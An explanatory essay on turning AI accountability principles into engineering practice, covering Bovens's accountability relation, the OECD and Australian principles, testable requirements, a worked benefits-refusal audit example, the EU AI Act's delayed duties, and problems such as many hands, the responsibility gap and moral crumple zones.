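# Putting AI accountability principles into engineering practice

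## What accountability means when an AI system is built

AI accountability means that people and organisations answer for the AI systems they build, supply or use. An AI system is software that works out from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, and doctors ask them clinical questions. When a system goes wrong, somebody will want to know who decided to use it, what they checked beforehand and what consequences they face.

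Governments and companies have so far addressed AI accountability mostly through principles, which are general statements of what AI should be or do. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, issued the first intergovernmental set, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Australian Government's *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019) followed a few months later. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020), a paper written mostly by Google staff, cites a count of at least 63 public-private initiatives with such statements. Critics find these principles too vague to hold anyone to, and they are easier to agree with than to act on. In a 2025 survey reported in *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian Government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical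 AI performance, while 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

Much of the work to close the gap between accountability principles and engineering practice borrows methods from other fields: hazard analysis from aviation, design controls from medicine, and model validation from finance. Whether this borrowing succeeds depends on what it is supposed to produce, and "accountability" is hard to define.

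### Five parts of one relation

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens complained that accountability had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it narrowly, as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

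When a bank uses an AI system to decide on home loans, the actor might be the bank, its head of lending or the company that supplied the model. The forum is whoever can demand an account, such as the bank's board, a regulator, a court or perhaps a refused applicant. The account covers such things as the data and models used, the intended use and foreseen malfunctions, which are all examples from *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024). A press release is not enough, because the actor must be obliged to give the account and it must stand up to questions. The judgement is the forum's conclusion about the actor's conduct. The consequence might be a fine, an order to withdraw the system or a ruined reputation.

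Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires sanctions. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions, even if nobody ever imposes one, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences", because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets people redress, and because a forum may also reward. The forum can also rely on others to act, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves parliament to apply pressure. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds more strictly that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens's broader wording fits AI better because many of the people who examine AI systems can only report what they find, though someone else must then be able to act on their reports.

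Judgement also requires standards. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) therefore lists them as a separate feature of the accountability relation. The five-part version includes them in judgement, where they are easy to overlook. An auditor cannot determine whether a lending model is fair until someone has defined fairness for those loans, and accountability cannot supply that definition. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) argues that accountability's main role is to check compliance with norms that people have already agreed on.

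An organisation can be accountable to one forum and not to another. Lechterman recounts a dispute over the World Bank, which is highly accountable to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics were each right about a different relation. An AI company can likewise answer to its board and paying customers but not to the people its system sorts and scores. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that people harmed through blameworthy action almost always qualify for a place in the forum. Bovens is more cautious on a related point. He notes that clients and interest groups often lack any power to judge or sanction, so whether they amount to a real forum has to be determined case by case.

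The useful actor to hold accountable is a person or an organisation, rather than the AI system itself. Lechterman reports an argument that the system could be the actor because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Raji and colleagues reject the idea because algorithms are not moral or legal agents, and *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that human-like systems encourage users to treat them as accountable persons anyway. Modifying the lending model may be a good repair, but it doesn't explain why people chose the data and tests they did or why they decided to release the model.

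### Four things that are not accountability

The OECD's explanatory page, *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, uses "responsibility" for a causal or moral link between an actor and an outcome, and "liability" for adverse legal implications. Lechterman notes that someone can be accountable without being responsible in this sense, when their subordinate, pet or machine caused the outcome. Transparency means that relevant information is available to the people concerned. A system is explainable if humans can understand the main factors behind a result.

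Transparency, explainability, responsibility and liability can all be present while accountability is missing. Suppose a bank's model misreads seasonal income, and the bank refuses a loan to a fruit picker who could easily have repaid it. The bank is transparent, because its website describes the model and its training data. The decision is explained, because the refusal letter lists the factors that weighed most. Responsibility is clear, because everyone in the team knows which engineer chose the income variable. The bank is also liable, because the law makes it pay a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal, though its insurer covers the sum without asking how the error arose. Yet nobody has had to justify the income variable to anyone who could question it, so the bank refuses the next fruit picker for the same reason.

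Bovens says of transparency in general that open information helps a forum but does not create one. Conversely, Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that transparency and explainability cannot achieve what people expect unless someone can hold organisations to account for providing them.

### What the OECD and Australian principles leave out

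Under the OECD's accountability principle, "AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the OECD's other AI principles. AI actors are those who play an active part in a system's life, including organisations that only operate it. They should ensure traceability to allow "responses to inquiry". Traceability is the ability to follow recorded links from an outcome back to the data, processes and decisions behind it. AI actors should also manage risks at every stage of the system's life.

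That supplies an actor and the raw material for an account, but no forum to question the actor, no judgement and no consequences. A neighbouring principle calls for information that lets people challenge an output that harms them, but it doesn't name a body to hear the challenge. The explanatory page adds that an organisation might conduct or allow audits "where justified", but it doesn't specify who decides when they are. However, the Recommendation is a political commitment and not a law, and the 38 governments could reasonably expect to create the forums and penalties themselves, so the omission matters only where they have not done so.

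Australia's version identifies the actor more clearly. Those responsible for each phase should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes of the AI systems". The longer text adds a forum only for systems with a significant impact on an individual's rights, which "should be accountable to external review", with timely and accurate information for independent oversight bodies. This wording makes the system accountable, where one would expect the people to be. For these systems the principle includes an actor, a forum, an account and presumably a judgement, but for all others it includes little beyond an actor. It sets no consequence in either case. Redress appears under a separate principle on contestability, which presents the possibility of redress as helping public trust.

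The Australian Government now refers to these principles mostly in the past tense and points industry to the 2025 guidance, which specifies more of the accountability relation. Its first practice is "Decide who is accountable". Under the guidance, organisations should name the people who answer for testing, third-party systems and complaints, and state the consequences for staff who act outside policy. They should also give affected people a route to redress and report serious incidents to regulators or the public. As written, this covers nearly the whole relation, though the forum is usually the actor's own employer. The guidance itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, though they may still face penalties under privacy, consumer or discrimination law.

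Research shows a similar weakness. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The studies focused mostly on oversight and disclosure and gave the least attention to enforcement and redress.

### The decisions someone may have to explain

Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct, but it also matters to engineers who have not built anything yet. Bovens observes that actors who expect a bad verdict adjust their plans. A team that knows which questions it may be asked can keep a record of the answers or make different choices.

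Accountability questions follow the system's lifecycle, the stages from first proposal to retirement. The OECD defines these stages as planning, data, model building, testing, release, operation and retirement, and allows for teams moving back and forth between them. It says this definition is used in the European Union, Japan and the United States. Several organisations usually share the decisions made during the lifecycle, which makes it hard to find the person accountable for each one.

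At the proposal stage, somebody decides whether to use AI at all. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), which draws on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at a research institute, classes this as a major design decision. The bank also decides whether the model will refuse applicants itself or only advise a loan officer, and whether staff can switch it off. It assesses whom the model might harm and decides how much risk is acceptable.

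The next questions are which past loans the model will learn from, whether the bank has the right to use those records, and who is missing from them. Records of repayment exist only for people who got a loan, so applicants whom the bank used to turn away are mostly missing. In training, someone decides what the model should predict, such as a missed payment within a year or a loss to the bank, which are different things. Someone also decides whether to build a model or adapt another company's, and how much accuracy to give up for privacy or for a model that people can interpret.

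Testing involves decisions that look purely technical but affect other people. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the example of checking a chatbot's answers against reference documents. An answer with three of its four claims supported scores 0.75, so it goes to a human reviewer if the threshold is 0.85 but is sent without review if the threshold is 0.7. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding which errors other people will have to accept, and Chaturvedi and colleagues want the reasons recorded.

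The National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks for documented authorisation from the accountable person at release, with a rationale based on the test results. This is probably the most useful record to keep, because it shows who approved the release and what evidence was available at the time.

The earlier answers go out of date once a system is in operation. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that providers, who develop or supply systems, change a model and its safety layers after release, while deployers, who use the systems in their own work, change the instructions and documents they give it. The system a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one running a week later, so someone has to decide what to monitor, which changes call for new tests and when to intervene. Lu and colleagues instead found a habit of doing a risk assessment once and then forgetting it. Their interviews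 took place in early 2021 at one institute where most people worked on research projects, so the finding is weak evidence about companies today.

Retiring an AI system gets the least thought. One of the interviewees said, "Whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control". But someone still chooses when to stop using the system, what replaces it and which records to keep. A bank that deletes the model and its logs on the last day cannot answer a complaint that arrives a month later.

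### Testing, validation, assurance and audit

People often use these four words interchangeably, and they answer different questions.

Testing means running the system on selected cases to see whether it behaves as expected. The bank feeds its model old applications and counts the errors. Validation is a check that the system is fit for its intended use, which is a wider matter. A model can pass every test on city applicants and be unfit for a bank that is about to lend in farming districts. Lu and colleagues put the contrast as one between outputs, such as accuracy, and outcomes: did the system bring the intended benefit and behave appropriately in the situation? (Engineers also speak of verification, a check against specified requirements. A system can satisfy a badly chosen requirement perfectly.)

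Assurance means giving others justified confidence that a system or process meets its requirements. A bank's engineers may be rightly sure of their model, but the board and the regulator did not build it, so they need evidence and an argument for why that evidence shows the model meets its requirements. Test results are usually part of the evidence but are rarely enough.

An audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone who did not build the system. Raji and colleagues quote a software standard that calls it "an independent evaluation of conformance of software products and processes". Because the definition includes processes, an auditor may never run the model, and may instead check whether the validation took place, who signed it and whether the bank followed its own policy. Internal auditors work for the same organisation as the builders and can normally see training data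 and unfinished models, while external auditors are more independent but often have much less access.

Passing one kind of check is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. Raji and colleagues give the analogy of a power plant that would pass ordinary quality checks because it produces electricity reliably, even though it pollutes its surroundings. Audits are also limited, because a company can comply fully with a poor standard.

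### Three questions for a borrowed method

Raji and colleagues take aerospace, medical devices and finance as models for AI. AI developers can easily copy the checklists and forms these industries use, but they won't necessarily get the same results, because copying a form doesn't recreate the pressure that made people fill it in honestly. Raji and colleagues cite a rate of one commercial airline accident per two million flights, which they say took manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators many years of joint effort to achieve. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep their development process auditable. In finance, a scandal in the 1970s and the legislation of that decade pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems.

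Anyone borrowing a method from another sector therefore has to ask what it achieved there (as far as its effect can be separated from other influences), which conditions made it work, and whether AI development has those conditions.

Kun gives the example of networking equipment makers, who bring their products to an industry-funded laboratory to confirm that they work with other companies' devices. The testing works because there are shared technical standards and because customers will not buy a wireless hotspot that connects to only some of their devices. Neither condition holds for a lending model. An applicant who is wrongly refused did not buy the model and may never learn of the mistake, and no technical standard defines the correct answer in her case. A laboratory could still test the model, but its maker would not face the same pressure to pass.

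Law can create such pressure where customers do not, as with compulsory vehicle inspections, another of Kun's examples. In 2025, Kun judged that neither the market nor the law was strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. That judgement covers AI products in general, and the answer to the third question can differ between uses and change over time. A bank buying a lending model can ask the supplier for its test methods and results, as the National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises, and can refuse to buy without them. The loan applicant does not buy the model, so cannot put the same pressure on the supplier.

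## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be tested

A bank that asks a supplier for test results has to know which results it wants, and a principle is too vague to specify them. "The model should be fair" could mean that the model refuses loans to men and women at the same rate, or that it wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy men and women at the same rate. A model can pass one of these checks and fail the other. A requirement is specific enough for a test to show when the model fails to meet it. Lu and colleagues found in their interviews that developers mostly omitted ethical requirements or wrote them as broad aims that nobody could verify.

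### The comparison with medicine

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes an influential argument that principles do not change engineering work by themselves. Many sets of AI principles have converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The medical principles do influence what doctors do, but Mittelstadt argues that AI principles should not be expected to influence developers in the same way, because the medical principles have four supports that AI development lacks.

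One support in medicine is that doctors and patients share an aim, which is for the patient to get well. Professional codes and regulation turn this into a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their employees owe their main duty to shareholders, and the developer, the buyer and the person whom the system assesses may all want different things. Ethical decisions about AI therefore become a competition between interests, while those in medicine are closer to a joint effort.

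The medical profession has also had centuries to work out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on people, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never learn how their choices affected anyone. Without a shared account of good practice, they interpret words such as "fairness" and "dignity" for themselves, and reasonable people do so in incompatible ways.

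Hospitals have proven methods for translating principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing bodies and precedents turn broad commitments into rules for clinical work, so doctors rarely need to cite a principle when they treat someone. Mittelstadt found no equally proven method in AI development, and noted that people can agree on a principle but disagree on the rules derived from it. Everyone at the bank may agree that lending should be fair and still disagree about how large a gap in refusal rates is acceptable, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification.

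The remaining support is enforcement. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. The ACM, one of the largest professional associations in computing, can expel a member, but expulsion doesn't stop that person from writing software. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, in which codes of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

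The argument is most convincing on enforcement, where it has evidence beyond the analogy. The rest depends on the claim that these four supports made principles effective in medicine. Medicine has all four, so the comparison cannot show whether principles need every one or would work well enough with sanctions alone. This matters in practice because a parliament can create sanctions in a few years but cannot create a professional history.

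Hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that they work under strict regulation that protects patients, while AI had no similar unified framework when he wrote. He would count the principled approach as a success if AI ethics led to such a framework, with clear duties to users and to the people whose data a system uses. The European Union has since passed a general law on AI, but it creates no fiduciary duty like a doctor's.

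Defenders also argue that principles influence professional culture. "Do no harm" gives a medical student almost no instruction, but it shapes how the student sees the job, and people who share a rule's aim are less likely to do only the minimum paperwork. This is plausible and compatible with Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles alone are not enough, although the meta-analysis suggests that culture also needs enforcement. Mittelstadt's proposals include independent audits, case studies inside companies to build precedents, and licences for developers of high-risk systems, beginning with uses such as police facial recognition.

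### An experiment with a code of ethics

The ACM intends its code of ethics to serve as a basis for ethical decisions, and McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. Slightly more than half, chosen at random, read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that the ACM code was the backbone, and they saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas, called vignettes, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most of the dilemmas came from a forum where programmers ask each other for advice.

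The code had no observed effect. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the 11 vignettes, among either students or professionals. One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen cars detected emissions tests and kept pollution within the limits only during them. In response to that vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

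This fits Mittelstadt's argument, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, and opinion on a vignette divided about evenly, the groups would have had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Some vignettes also left little room for the ACM code to change people's answers. In one, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office rather than copy company code to a personal drive. The comparison group had also read an ethical message, so the experiment measured what the ACM code adds to a general appeal to ethics.

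Vignettes measure what people intend to do when nothing is at stake. A developer who refuses on a questionnaire faces no deadline or angry manager, and one who agrees might in real life have asked a colleague first, an option the questionnaire didn't include. The fictional company also never enforced its code. McNamara and colleagues note that in other fields, several studies found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, while others found no effect. Showing developers a code once probably achieves little, but the experiment did not test what a code does after years of training and enforcement.

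McNamara and colleagues also found that none of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate afterwards had agreed to write the test-evading software. They suggest that students may learn more from concrete scandals than from a code of ethics. However, the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Dieselgate, and those who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

### Ethical rules for coding agents

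Developers now also write instructions for AI coding agents, which write and run code with limited human direction. The agents read these instructions from configuration files before or during their work. In *Ethics by Configuration* (October 2026), Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied 40,079 such files from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used two language models to find statements matching any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand. They estimated that about 85% of the files the models flagged actually contained such a statement.

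At least one such statement appeared in 39.4% of the files and 61.5% of the projects. Accountability was the most frequent principle, in 20.6% of files, while contestability and human-centred values each appeared in 1.2%. The files contain rules as concrete as "stop and tell the user which variables are needed", so developers evidently can write specific rules in the areas that principles cover, at least where the subject is close to their daily work. This partly answers the complaint that principles are too abstract to act on.

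The rules mostly protect the people who make the software. In the samples that Gao and colleagues read closely, 57% named developers, project maintainers or community members, and 20% named end users or society. Fairness usually meant translating the interface or making it usable for people with disabilities, and none of the 93 fairness files addressed discrimination. Accountability mostly meant requiring a human's approval before the agent acts, which 57 of the 95 accountability files called for. Only 15 called for a human to review what the agent produced. A developer can meet an approval requirement in two seconds without anyone asking for a reason.

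Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow the rules, so these findings don't show that the rules work. They counted statements by their content, so a rule against deleting files without permission counts towards an ethics principle even if its author only wanted to avoid losing work. Almost all the rules are ordinary prose, which an agent can disregard. Structured files, such as settings that block an action, made up 1.4% of the files with ethics statements.

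### From principle to evidence

Engineers can turn a principle into something an outsider can examine in four steps: a requirement, a control, a test and evidence. For a coding agent with access to a company's passwords, the principle that AI systems should keep data secure might become the requirement that no password ever enters the shared code. A control is a measure that helps meet the requirement, such as a program that scans every change and blocks those containing a password. Gao and colleagues suggest that projects add a scan of this kind to their written instructions. To test the control, the team plants dummy passwords and counts how many get through. The evidence is a dated record of the test, including the versions of the agent and the scanner, so that someone outside the team can inspect the record and repeat the test.

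People often mistake one step for another. A company may present its password scanner as proof of security, when it has only shown that a control exists. Or it may test the scanner thoroughly against a badly chosen requirement. If passwords can also leak through error messages, a perfect score on shared code is weak evidence of security. A sceptical reader therefore has to check what evidence supports each requirement and what part of the principle each requirement covers.

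*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) advises developers to make ethical requirements measurable where they reasonably can and to avoid vague ones. It also warns that nobody can fully specify a system that acts with some independence. Developers cannot list in advance every harmful way an agent might complete a task, so they still need to monitor the system after release, even if it passed every test beforehand.

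### Software qualities and governance matters

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have worked for several years on turning principles into testable requirements. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, divide the eight Australian principles into two groups. The first group is wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, and reliability and safety. These resemble software qualities, such as speed or dependability, which describe how well a system does its work. The second group is transparency, contestability and accountability. These are governance matters, which concern how people can inspect the system, challenge it and find out who answers for it.

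The division helps engineers decide where to look for a test. They can measure reliability by running the system, but running it won't show whether an organisation answers complaints. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise relying more on technical measures for principles that can be defined and quantified, and more on the development process for those that can't. Some principles don't fit this division well, and Zhu and colleagues concede that it is hard to establish whether a system adequately serves wellbeing or human values.

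For accountability, the 2022 roadmap proposes that the system include a function that traces who is responsible for each phase of its lifecycle and for its outcomes. An engineer can build and test it, but in Bovens's terms it only identifies the actor. The organisation still needs a forum that will use the information, and software cannot provide one.

The CSIRO group has also produced tools for the individual steps. Its question bank helps teams find risks that their requirements don't cover. Lu and colleagues describe patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring design problems, and list each one's users, lifecycle stage, benefits, drawbacks and known uses. Their "decision mode switcher", for example, lets users appeal and lets operators override the AI or turn it off, but it takes extra development work and is less suitable for systems that must respond almost instantly. The group's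 metrics catalogue lists things to measure in the system and in the organisation around it. These tools give a team a starting point, but the team still has to decide what result is good enough.

### A worked example: refusing a benefit claim

Suppose a public agency uses an AI system to recommend whether to pay a disability benefit claim, refuse it or examine it further. The agency has promised to be "accountable" for its refusals, and it turns the promise into the following requirements.

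| | Case owner | Reason | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | Every refusal has a named employee with the power to reverse it | Every refusal has a logged reason that gives the rule applied and the fact about the claimant that triggered it | Every appeal against a refusal gets a written answer within 30 days from someone other than the case owner |
| **Control** | The software will not send a refusal while the owner's name is missing | The form has separate fields for the rule and the fact | The software alerts a manager on day 20 |
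| **Test** | Compare the names on a random sample of refusals with the list of authorised staff | Have a second person look for the rule and the fact in each sampled case | Compare the dates of appeals and answers |
| **Evidence** | The sample, the staff list and the result | The second person's signed findings | The dated letters |

If an auditor draws 300 refusals at random from the past year and finds no gaps, some other refusals may still have failed the requirements, but the auditor can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the auditor can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. By the rule of three, the upper limit at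 95% confidence after n clean cases is roughly 3 divided by n.

At an agency that refuses 40,000 claims a year, a failure rate just below 1% would still mean almost 400 faulty refusals. To support a limit of 0.1%, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 cases and find no failures. The sample also tests the appeals requirement less thoroughly than the others. If only 30 of the 300 claimants appealed, the auditor could show only that the failure rate for appeals is below about 10%, even if none of those appeals failed the requirement. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample of appeals.

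The calculation also assumes that the auditor sampled from all refusals, including any that never reached the log, that the checker notices every gap, and that the agency has not changed the process since. But a single faulty case is enough to show that the requirement has not been met, because it covers every refusal.

The agency could meet every requirement and still leave much of the promise unmet. The logged fact may be false. A case owner with 200 cases a day may have the power to reverse a refusal but no time to read the file, and staff may paste the same reason into every case because the form requires one. The agency could answer every appeal on time and reject them all. The requirements also don't cover people whom the agency underpays or keeps waiting for months, or people who were wrongly refused but are too ill to appeal. The agency can fill some of these gaps. For instance, it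 can test whether refusals were right, which the original requirements don't do, by having an experienced officer decide a sample of refused claims again without seeing the system's recommendation.

These requirements also only partly establish the accountability relation Bovens describes. The claimant can question the agency and somebody has to answer, but the person who judges the appeal works for the same agency, and the agency faces no consequences if it loses. A fuller set of requirements would send unresolved appeals to an independent tribunal, set a date for back payment, and report the number of reversed refusals to a body that can order changes to the system.

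### When two principles conflict

Logging the reason for a decision can conflict with privacy. To explain why it refused a disability claim, the agency has to record something about the claimant's health. A detailed record kept for years makes the agency easier to hold accountable, but the claimant's privacy is better protected if the record is short and soon deleted. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give audit logs as an example of this conflict. In their training course, engineers look for alternative measures, or combinations of them, that serve both aims, and then have to justify any conflict that remains.

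The benefits agency could log the rule and a reference to the medical file instead of the diagnosis, let only the people handling an appeal open the file, and delete the log entry once the time for appeals and audits has passed. This removes most of the conflict, but if a researcher asks five years later whether the system treated people with mental illness more harshly, the data needed to answer may be gone.

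When two principles conflict, someone has to decide which loss to accept. In the CSIRO interviews, developers usually followed one principle and overrode the other, rather than leaving the final decision to the people affected or their representatives. Mittelstadt's point about justification applies here too, because people can agree that privacy and accountability both matter and still disagree about how long to keep a medical record. The agency should therefore treat the retention period as a separate decision, with a named decision-maker, a recorded reason and a review date.

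### What law and standards supply

Legislators can make some of these choices for everyone. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers must manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, write technical documentation, build in logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They also need a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting the system on the market. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People significantly affected by a decision made using a high-risk system can in many cases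 ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it.

The benefits agency's case owner and logged reason therefore have rough counterparts in the Act, but the appeal does not. People can complain to a supervisory authority about a breach of the Act, but the right to appeal against a refused benefit comes from other law. The Act also sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, though each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities.

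Many of the duties still contain words that an engineer cannot test directly, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU meant to fill in the detail with harmonised standards, which are technical standards that it publishes officially for this purpose. A system that conforms to one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

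The missing standards were one reason for postponing the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act, and the National Law Review reports that it entered into force on 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit, employment and public benefits, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Modulos, a company that sells AI governance software, notes that such systems must still comply by 2 August 2030 if a public authority uses them. A benefits agency that installed its system in 2026 and does not significantly change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply.

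Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the EU only delayed the high-risk duties, which Raposo considers excessive, instead of changing them. People who support the duties also have reason to worry, because the delay gives engineers clearer requirements only if the remaining standards arrive before the new dates.

Organisations can also adopt voluntary standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's management, so a certified agency may still run a system that makes many wrong refusals. Unlike conformity with the EU's harmonised standards, certification does not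 by itself bring a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 2023, is looser. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations set up policies and roles, work out where a system operates and whom it may harm, measure the risks, and then decide what to do about them. NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, and they choose their own measures and limits. A benefits agency that followed both documents would have people assigned to measure wrongful refusals and a procedure for acting on the results, but it would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals are too many.

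## Deciding who answers for what

Someone has to decide how many wrongful refusals the benefits agency will tolerate. If the agency doesn't name that person in advance, everyone who contributed to the decision can later say that someone else made it. An inquiry may find that a statistician proposed a figure, a committee noted it, a supplier tuned the system to match it and a minister wanted faster decisions.

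### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures of programming, design, testing and management.

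Thompson thought that contributing to a harm alongside many others excuses no one, because one person's blame does not shrink when others are also to blame. An engineer who saw the errors and kept quiet is no less at fault because her manager kept quiet too. Thompson's reasoning is also the best objection to treating the problem of many hands as insoluble.

A forum can also demand an account before it apportions blame. According to Bovens, it can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member for the whole result, or each member for their own part. Fining the organisation is simplest, but the people who made the decision may be unaffected. Judging each person's part is fairest but requires evidence of who did what, which an organisation can supply only if it divided the work clearly beforehand.

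### The responsibility gap

The problem of many hands leaves too many candidates for blame, but Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be none. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person knows how it will behave and can control it. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Society must then either stop using such machines or accept harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

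The main objection is that people often answer for things they cannot predict in detail. A dog's owner doesn't know whom it will bite, but knows that dogs bite and chooses whether to use a lead. Releasing an unpredictable system is also a choice. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make, not on how complex the technology is.

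Matthias's argument still applies if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and an unforeseen kind of harm occurs. Blaming the developer may then be unfair, but a forum can still require it to explain which precautions it took. The responsibility gap matters more in criminal law, where guilt often depends on a state of mind. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, notes that the offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person's intent, which is hard to prove when a model acts on its own.

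### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, people sometimes blame whoever was nearest to the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system's reputation and its maker. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing because of automation. Much of the public discussion afterwards focused on pilot error.

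The benefits agency's overloaded case owner is in a similar position. She would be held responsible if a newspaper reported a wrongful refusal that she had no time to check.

But operators are sometimes at fault, and the idea can become an excuse for them. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. American investigators found that the safety operator had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had watched the road. They also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. She had more control than Elish's term suggests, though a company that pays one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect lapses. Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on whether they had the time, information and power to prevent the harm.

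### What developers feel they answer for

In *This is Just a Prototype*, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight people on three Finnish healthcare projects. The teams were building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation, a speech-based tool to help with diagnosis and an indoor navigation tool. All three were prototypes, but real customers were testing them. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected developers there to think more about ethics than developers elsewhere. They coded the transcripts quote by quote and checked which of the developers' concerns had led to any action.

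The developers felt most responsible for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They raised some ethical concerns as the interviews went on but had done little about them. No team had discussed how its system might affect the people concerned. They considered physical harm, found none likely, and concluded that their systems could do no notable harm.

Practitioners disagreed about whether responsibility was part of their work. The data analyst on the marginalisation tool said the prototype "doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it". A developer of the navigation tool said, "We developers are all responsible", but did not see what responsibility had to do with product development. In practice, both views leave an accountability forum with no specific person to question. The diagnostic team thought it was enough to stress that their tool only advised doctors, which could put the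 doctors in a moral crumple zone.

Eight people, five of them in junior roles, cannot represent a profession. Vakkuri and colleagues also overstate their result when they write of "complete ignorance of ethical consideration". The developers did have concerns, but nobody on their teams had the job of acting on them.

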